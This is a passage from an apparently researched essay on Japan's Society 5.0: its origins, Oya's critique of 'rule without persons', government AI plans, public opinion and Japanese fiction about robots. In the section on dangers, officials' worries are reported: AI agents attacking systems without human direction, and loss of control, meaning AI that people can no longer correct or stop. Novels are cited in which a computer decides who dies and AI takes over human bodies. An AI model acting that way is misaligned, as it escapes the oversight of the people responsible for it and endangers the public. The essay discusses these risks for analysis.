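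### Looking for a paper trail

If the futurists influenced Society 5.0 directly, the most likely place to find evidence is in the preparations for the 2016 plan. The Cabinet Office paid Mitsubishi Research Institute, a private think tank, for a study of future societies to help draft the plan. *第4期科学技術基本計画における科学技術イノベーションのシステム改革等のフォローアップに係る調査 報告書* (2014) was the result. Mitsubishi subcontracted part of the wider project to the Institute for Future Engineering, the later name of the institute whose first director was Hayashi. An organisation with roots in the futurists' circle therefore worked on the government's preparations, although the report does not specify which part it did.

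The researchers said their reading included works of futures studies, for which they used the old word *miraigaku*. Their table of sources, however, lists none of the futurists of the 1960s, though it ends in "etc." and may be incomplete. It includes the European Commission's *The World in 2025*, the American intelligence community's *Global Trends 2030*, Shell's energy scenarios, and books by Peter Drucker, Jared Diamond and Lee Kuan Yew. The Japanese entries are mostly recent forecasts from ministries and research institutes. In the researchers' interviews with nine experts, the information society came up as one kind of social infrastructure, alongside energy.

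They did sort forecasts into futures that people wish for and futures that extend existing trends, which recalls Katō's advice to begin from a desirable future. But foresight specialists abroad use similar categories. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016), a history of Japan's national forecasts by a German researcher who worked on some of them, separates possible, probable and preferred futures.

The commission proves that the Cabinet Office wanted material of this kind, but not that the drafters used it. If they did, they are more likely to have taken social problems from it than a theory of stages, because its main subjects were an ageing population, the cost of care, shrinking regions and energy.

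Hayashi's institute had another route into government through the national Delphi surveys, which it ran for many years with the state's science policy institute. Cuhls reports that reforms in 2001 brought the surveys closer to the prime minister's science council, and that their results supported a national innovation strategy called Innovation 25. The Mitsubishi study used both the strategy and the latest survey as sources, and an official from the science policy institute observed its working group. The surveys are a line of descent from the futurists' time, but they passed down a method of asking experts when particular technologies would arrive, not a theory of history. Even the method's influence is uncertain, since policymakers did not know about the surveys at all, according to one evaluation.

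The Institute for Future Engineering's annual report for 2018 describes a later study, in which a panel chaired by the head of RIKEN, a national research body, imagined the world a hundred years ahead. The study's forecasts date from 2017, so it cannot have shaped the 2016 plan. The institute meant the work to serve government policy but named no client. It modelled the study on newspaper predictions from January 1901, which had foreseen air conditioning and wireless telephones, and compared them with forecasts from 1960 and 1998. The 1960 forecast came from the Science and Technology Agency, three years before Umesao's essay. Hayashi's old institute thus found its precedents in work that predated Hayashi's own circle. Its chart of possible futures included a "Society 10.0".

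### One more than Germany?

There is a simpler explanation of the number. Some critics think that Society 5.0 was little more than Japan's answer to Industrie 4.0, which the German government had promoted since 2011 to computerise and connect factories. The dates fit, the names are alike, and both programmes depend on linking physical equipment to computer models.

The German sequence cannot explain the Japanese one, however, because it counts only industrial revolutions. Industrie 4.0 is the fourth, after steam power, mass production and automation by computer. Steam power and mass production both fall within Japan's Society 3.0, and the German sequence leaves out hunting and farming, Japan's first two stages. The aims differ too. Oya accepts a distinction made by researchers from Hitachi and the University of Tokyo, in which the German programme makes factories smart and the Japanese one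 is meant to do the same for a whole society. Germany could have supplied the fashion for version numbers and much of the technical vocabulary, but Japan's planners must have found their longer history somewhere else.

Harayama mentioned neither Germany nor the futurists when explaining the plan to Hitachi. The influences Harayama named were the innovation strategy that the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2010, and the Sustainable Development Goals that the United Nations agreed in September 2015. Harayama had been a deputy director at the OECD from 2010 to 2012, so this is first-hand testimony. Harayama also cited Japan's shrinking workforce and the spread of digital services such as Uber. But Harayama hoped to offer "a new guiding principle for innovation from Japan to the world", and a planner with that ambition had little reason to credit a German programme. The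 same wish to be seen as original had helped to shape the Fifth Generation project.

Ten years on, Kinoshita has re-examined the question through the history of technology. Kinoshita argues that people came to see Society 5.0 as a product of the Fourth Industrial Revolution because the two phrases became popular at about the same time, and that this view does not necessarily reflect what its proposers intended. The dates partly support this. The World Economic Forum made the Fourth Industrial Revolution famous at its meeting of 20 to 23 January 2016, and the Japanese cabinet adopted its plan on 22 January, too early for the plan to be a response to the meeting. The dates are weaker evidence against the influence of Industrie 4.0, which was already nearly five years old.

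Society 5.0 therefore most plausibly has mixed origins. By 2016 the idea of an information society was widely known in Japan, and the planners could number the stages of society without having read Masuda. Harayama's testimony documents the international influences on the plan. German influence is likely, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, and the futurists' influence was at most indirect.

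### Rule without persons

Oya argues that Society 5.0 has a clear and unsettling meaning, which is a way of governing by observing people instead of asking them to decide. Oya is replying to critics who call the term a buzzword and complain that nobody has explained what the "fusion" of cyberspace and physical space is.

Oya's argument starts from the places where people still connect goods and information. A shop's till reads the barcode on a bar of chocolate, but customers have no barcodes, so Japanese shop assistants used to press a key for the customer's apparent age and sex. They could guess wrongly or not bother. People also have to act on the information a system sends back. A navigation system may warn of a traffic jam, but the driver may miss the warning or distrust the new route. People are therefore unreliable parts of the system, and sensors can replace the shop assistant and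 a self-driving car can replace the driver. People are still needed as users, such as the occupants of an air-conditioned room, but the system only has to measure them, and their deliberate choices interfere with it. Oya calls this "rule without persons", meaning without persons who decide and act.

Oya admits that much of this would be welcome. The difficulty comes when the system can make better choices for people than they would make themselves. A vending machine with access to medical records could hide the salty soup from a customer with high blood pressure. The usual objection to such paternalism is that officials are no wiser than the people they interfere with. Oya thinks this objection will fail as AI improves, so anyone who wants to defend individual choice needs a reason that would hold even if the machine were right.

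Oya looks for that reason in behaviour that normally seems like a fault. A poor mother buys a single bowl of noodles, gives it to her child and says that she isn't hungry. A smart speaker that can measure hunger would contradict her. In the Greek story of Troy, a king orders a servant to kill the infant Paris, but the servant abandons the baby instead and a shepherd saves him. The servant could show mercy only because the order depended on him to carry it out. Courts and police also rely on discretion. A camera that fines people for crossing on red might fine someone who turns back to help an old man who has fallen. If detection were certain, penalties could be very light, and governments might see less need for hearings and appeals. Civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law they think unjust, would be impossible if nobody could break the law.

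This is why, for Oya, officials talk so much about being human-centred. When people make and enforce the rules, some humanity gets in without anyone planning it. A system that enforces its own decisions lacks this human involvement, so its designers have to build in human values at the start, and they will not foresee everything. Oya leaves a choice between trusting the design to be complete and keeping people in the process to correct it.

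The researchers from Hitachi and the University of Tokyo expect systems that inform people's decisions to exist alongside systems that act automatically. They think AI may find the best way to reach a goal, but people will decide what counts as best. Krikke says much the same. Oya answers that they give no reason why the two kinds of system should stay in balance, when leaving people out is always more efficient. And if a government defines well-being as something it can measure, a machine could work out the goal as well as the means. The 2021 plan made well-being central to Society 5.0 but did not settle whether this meant measurable health and comfort or the life a person would choose.

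Oya's argument is a forecast about a finished system, and most of the devices in that system still involve people in their decisions. Oya offers the argument as a conjecture about why officials stress human-centredness. But Masuda would have recognised the danger of rule without persons, since the "automated state" he warned against is closer to it than anything in the official descriptions of Society 5.0.

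Oya's reply only partly answers the charge that Society 5.0 is an empty slogan. It gives "fusion" a precise meaning, but the government did not keep to that meaning. Harayama wanted the concept to stay open so that citizens could fill it in, and compared it to an economic theory that the OECD had refined over years of debate. The cabinet gave the concept a new purpose in 2021, and in 2026 defined the society it wanted without mentioning the fusion on which Oya's interpretation depends.

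## Is Japan as optimistic about intelligent machines as it is said to be?

The Japanese government is optimistic about AI, which it expects to ease a labour shortage and revive the economy. The public is less clearly optimistic. Only about a quarter of Japanese people had used generative AI by early 2025, and when pollsters ask how they feel about AI, the most common answer is a mixture of hope and worry. The Society and some of Japan's best-known novelists have asked darker questions than the government has. Some scholars also doubt that Japan's affection for robots is as old or as spontaneous as engineers and officials have made it sound.

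### What the government promises

The government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019 as guidance for building Society 5.0. They are based on human dignity, diversity and sustainability. Under them, AI should respect basic rights and extend people's abilities. Further principles cover education, privacy, security, fair competition, accountability and innovation. None of them has legal force. In May 2025 parliament passed an AI law, mainly to promote AI. It requires the government to draw up a national plan and guidelines and lets officials look into cases of harm, but it sets no penalties for companies that ignore the guidelines.

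The first plan under the law was the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which the cabinet adopted that December. Its goal is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", but it admits that people in Japan did not yet use AI actively in daily life or at work, and that Japanese investment had fallen behind even that of some smaller economies. Officials hoped to catch up by offering trustworthiness, a quality they thought the world already admired in Japan.

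Less than seven months later, the cabinet replaced this plan with the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). By then AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, were spreading quickly, and officials wanted every organisation to rethink how it makes decisions with AI in mind. They put most of their hope in AI that learns the know-how of particular trades, such as shipbuilding, and in "physical AI", which includes robots and self-driving vehicles. They again promised a human-centred society. Officials project that faster adoption will add 0.2 percentage points to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. That would help a slow-growing economy, but it is much more modest than the computopia Masuda envisioned.

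Officials have also begun to describe what daily life could be like in 2030. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), reported that they showed a government panel some examples in October. In one, people receive the public support they need without applying for it. This is a benign form of what Oya called rule without persons, since the state would have to identify people's needs before they asked for help.

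Japan's ambition has shrunk since the Fifth Generation project, whose planners expected the country to lead. Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that the government plans to state in its national security documents that Japan should be a leading AI nation after the United States and China. The government also wants to depend less on foreign AI. Much of the apparent enthusiasm in these documents is therefore worry about falling further behind.

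### Which dangers officials name

In the first plan, officials listed false outputs, discrimination, crime, excessive dependence on AI, loss of privacy, disinformation and cyberattacks, and accepted that such risks "understandably cause public anxiety". In the second, they added dangers from AI agents. One malfunction might set off others until a large system fails, or it might be unclear who is responsible for an agent's actions. Agents might also find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them without human direction. The Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reported that the drafters had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

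The second plan does not use the phrase "loss of control", which usually refers to AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Officials came closest to the subject in a footnote on human responsibility, which distinguishes several arrangements under discussion. A human "in the loop" takes part directly in a task the AI is doing. A human "on the loop" designs and monitors the process but leaves the task to the AI, and a human "in the lead" uses AI as a tool and keeps the initiative. These arrangements establish who should answer for a decision, but they all assume that the AI will keep to the role its designers give it, and people who worry about loss of control doubt that it will.

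Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae went further on 9 November 2026, when she told an online meeting hosted by the French government that loss of control was a new security challenge alongside cyberattacks (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). But Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that she did not sign the closing document. This was presumably the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Not signing is weak evidence that Japan does not care about the subject, since the Paris Call credits the Hiroshima process, the international framework for AI governance that Japan launched, and Takaichi told the same meeting that Japan wants to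 host an AI summit soon.

In practice, the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2024, would have to detect dangerous behaviour. It evaluates AI models, helps to write safety guidelines, and belongs to a network of similar institutes in other countries. In the first plan, the cabinet promised to double AISI's staff immediately, using the British institute, which had about 200 people, as a benchmark. In the second, it assigned AISI to test advanced models for threats to national security and to collect reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. It also wanted evaluation results to reach the ministries that write the rules.

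AISI evaluates AI but does not regulate it, and its access to companies' models may depend on their goodwill. When Takaichi presented the second plan in July 2026, she said the government would review the AI law and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI, which implies that the existing rules were not enough.

The review is moving more slowly than the effort to remove obstacles to AI. Akinai (2026), in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合*, reported that a new government council gave companies until 30 October to say which regulations hindered them, while details of stronger AI governance would not come until after the New Year. The government has responded faster to cyberattacks. On 6 November Takaichi announced about 10 billion yen from the reserve budget for urgent measures and asked for a system for critical infrastructure operators to report attacks within hours if possible. Japanese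 officials thus take the misuse of AI seriously and have started to spend money to counter it, but they have only recently begun to speak about AI that escapes human control.

### What the public thinks

About 27 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, according to the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, compared with 59 per cent in Germany, 69 per cent in the United States and 81 per cent in China. The most common reasons Japanese non-users gave were that they had no need for it and did not know how to use it. The government aims to raise the Japanese figure to 50 per cent in the near term and eventually to 80 per cent, according to a press report that thinknablog translated in *国民の生成AI利用、将来8割* (2025).

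We cannot tell from low use whether people are hopeful or afraid. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 outside the United States, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country 16 per cent were mainly excited, 34 per cent mainly concerned and 42 per cent equally both. "Equally both" was also the most common answer in Japan. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, a much larger share than in Japan, so an American visitor could easily mistake Japan's lower level of concern for enthusiasm.

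Research on political debate suggests the same. Schneider and Yu (2025), in *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, summarise Diletta Fabiani's study of official documents and parliamentary debates from 2021 to 2024. Fabiani found that the government presented AI as inevitable and Japan as open to it, and concluded that the government, not the population, was the main force promoting AI. A study of official texts can't measure what the public feels, but this conclusion fits the figures on use.

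Japan therefore stands out more for how little its people use AI than for how hopeful they are about it. The many non-users who saw no need for AI can fairly be called "indifferent", but the word fits less well for the large group who told Pew they were both excited and concerned. These surveys were also conducted before most people had heard of AI agents.

### The Society's later doubts

The Society took up the question of intelligent machines some years before the government wrote its principles. The Japan Society for Futures Studies (2015) announced a public meeting, "Do humans have a future?", to be held that November at a Tokyo science museum. The organisers devoted the first session to whether evolved machines and humans can coexist (kyōsei). They asked whether the "singularity", a point around 2045 at which machines might surpass people, would really come, and proposed to look for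 a path of coexistence.

Kumon Shumpei, the Society's president and a theorist of the information society, was one of the session's two chairs. The scheduled speakers were Matsuo Yutaka, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who had just published a book on whether AI will surpass humans, and Kobayashi Masakazu, a researcher at a telecommunications company's institute. Other sessions dealt with living to a hundred and with what it means to be Japanese. Oya, who later criticised Society 5.0, was due to speak in the session on being Japanese.

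The programme of the 2015 meeting contains questions and no answers, but in those questions the organisers treated harmony between people and machines as something that might be impossible. Official language usually presents it as a goal that good policy will reach. The audience was small, since the room held 84 people. Matsuo later chaired the government's AI strategy council, but he attended the meeting as a guest with his own expertise, so it would be an overstatement to say that he carried the Society's ideas into government.

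Wada Yūji, the Society director whose slide history lists the founders, moved further from the official line in 2021. On the last slide, marked as his personal opinion, he called for futures research to abandon the pursuit of growth above all else, Western-type values and human-centredness. He did not explain what he meant by human-centredness, but next to the other two items, his call to abandon it looks more like an objection to putting human wants above everything else than a plea on behalf of machines.

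Even so, Wada wanted researchers to abandon the government's ideal of a human-centred society. He does not speak for every member, but the founders had already been uneasy about technology, and nothing in Wada's slide or the 2015 programme suggests that the Society became an uncritical supporter of government policy.

### Where the talk of harmony comes from

Officials attribute their enthusiasm to a shortage of workers. At a meeting with robotics companies on 12 November 2026, Takaichi said that physical AI lets people and robots work together rather than taking people's jobs, and that it will relieve labour shortages that are especially serious outside the big cities. Fabiani found the same argument about an ageing and shrinking population in the earlier documents. This is the best-documented explanation for the tone of government policy, and a sensible one, because robots are less threatening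 when they fill jobs that nobody has applied for.

It explains public feeling less well. Italy's population is almost as old as Japan's, and Italians were among the most worried people in Pew's survey. The institutions that care for the old and the sick have not adopted AI quickly either. Only 8.9 per cent of organisations in medicine, nursing care and welfare had introduced or used generative AI, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Robots are a different technology, but the anthropologist James Wright found that they tended to create extra work for staff when he watched care workers use them in a Japanese nursing home for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023).

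Industrial interest explains much that the labour shortage does not explain. In the same speech, Takaichi set a target of ten million AI robots in use by 2040 and a market of 20 trillion yen for Japanese companies, more than 30 per cent of the world total. She added that Japan had to earn foreign currency. Japan hopes to sell robots to the world, which gives it a good reason to describe them as colleagues. Industrial interest also explains why the emphasis is on robots and factory data, where Japanese companies are strong, rather than on chatbots, where they are weak.

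The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argued in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018) that conservative politicians liked robots partly because robots could support the traditional family and let Japan avoid admitting more immigrants. One of her main examples was Innovation 25, the national strategy that had drawn on the Delphi surveys. Takaichi was the minister responsible for it in 2007. Her remarks in 2026 continue a programme she has promoted for almost twenty years, so we can explain them without appealing to national character.

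Many people point to a Japanese "robot culture" with deep roots as the explanation. For *Inventing Japan's "Robotics Culture"* (2014), Selma Šabanović, who studies how people interact with robots, interviewed and observed Japanese roboticists. She found that they invoked culture to justify their research and help the public accept it, for example by connecting robots with traditional crafts. As engineers, officials and journalists repeat such connections, people come to regard them as a tradition. Takaichi similarly credited Japan's strength in physical AI to its culture of making things and its passion for precision. A partly invented tradition can still influence those who grow up with it, but it can't be the original cause of the policies that helped to create it.

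Religion is a popular explanation of the same kind. Schneider and Yu write that Asian views of AI are rooted in Confucianism, Buddhist ethics and "techno-animism", the feeling that machines may have something like a spirit. They say these traditions value social harmony. The anthropologist Daniel White has studied Japanese engineers who work with Buddhists, including the makers of a meditation app and of an android bodhisattva that teaches visitors at a Zen temple. In an abstract for the German Institute for Japanese Studies, White reports that until recently engineers who modelled emotion in machines relied mainly on Western psychology. If Buddhism were the old source of Japan's ease with machines, engineers would probably have turned to it sooner. White also argues that the Buddhist projects challenge the usual ideal of human-centred AI, so they are poor evidence that religion inspired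 the official version of that ideal.

### Friendly robots and fatal ones

Popular stories are the remaining possible explanation, above all Tezuka Osamu's comics about the boy robot Astro Boy. These stories probably made robots more familiar, but Japanese fiction has never portrayed robots only as friendly. Schneider and Yu also summarise a study by Victor Marquet-Saget, who compared five animated works from 1980 to 2023 and found that they often balance friendly AI characters with a "Frankenstein complex", the fear that a creation will turn on its maker. The sample is small, but it includes *Astro Boy*.

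Hoshi Shin'ichi (1926–1997), who ranks with Komatsu among Japan's three great science fiction writers, was darker. Michaela Oberwinkler discusses several of his very short stories in another abstract for the German Institute for Japanese Studies. In one, a parrot-shaped robot sits on its owner's shoulder and turns a few blunt words into elaborate sentences, much as ChatGPT does. In "Miss Bokko", a robot in a bar keeps up conversations by repeating what customers say to her. A lovesick customer gives her a poisoned drink, the owner drains it out and serves it to everyone else, and she is left alone in a silent bar. In a third story, a government computer decides who lives and who dies.

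Oberwinkler contrasts Hoshi with a prevailing Japanese belief that new technology improves life, but his stories were popular, so the belief may be less universal than she suggests. Novelists became even gloomier after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. For the same workshop, Kristina Iwata-Weickgenannt describes a wave of novels about contaminated and often authoritarian futures. In Kawakami Hiromi's *Ōkina tori ni sarawarenai yō* (2016), humans have died out and AI has taken over human bodies, after which nature seems to recover its balance, a very different kind of harmony from the one the government envisions.

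The two AI plans do not mention the futurists, and officials use the word "collaborate" in the English versions, which suggests a workplace more than Masuda's voluntary communities. Scholars are readier to make the connection. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), whose subtitle asks whether Society 5.0 is "ethics-washing", or professing ethical principles for show, lists the 1972 plan from Masuda's institute in its bibliography. This suggests how a historian of the subject might trace the idea, but it is not evidence of what officials had read when they wrote the AI plans.
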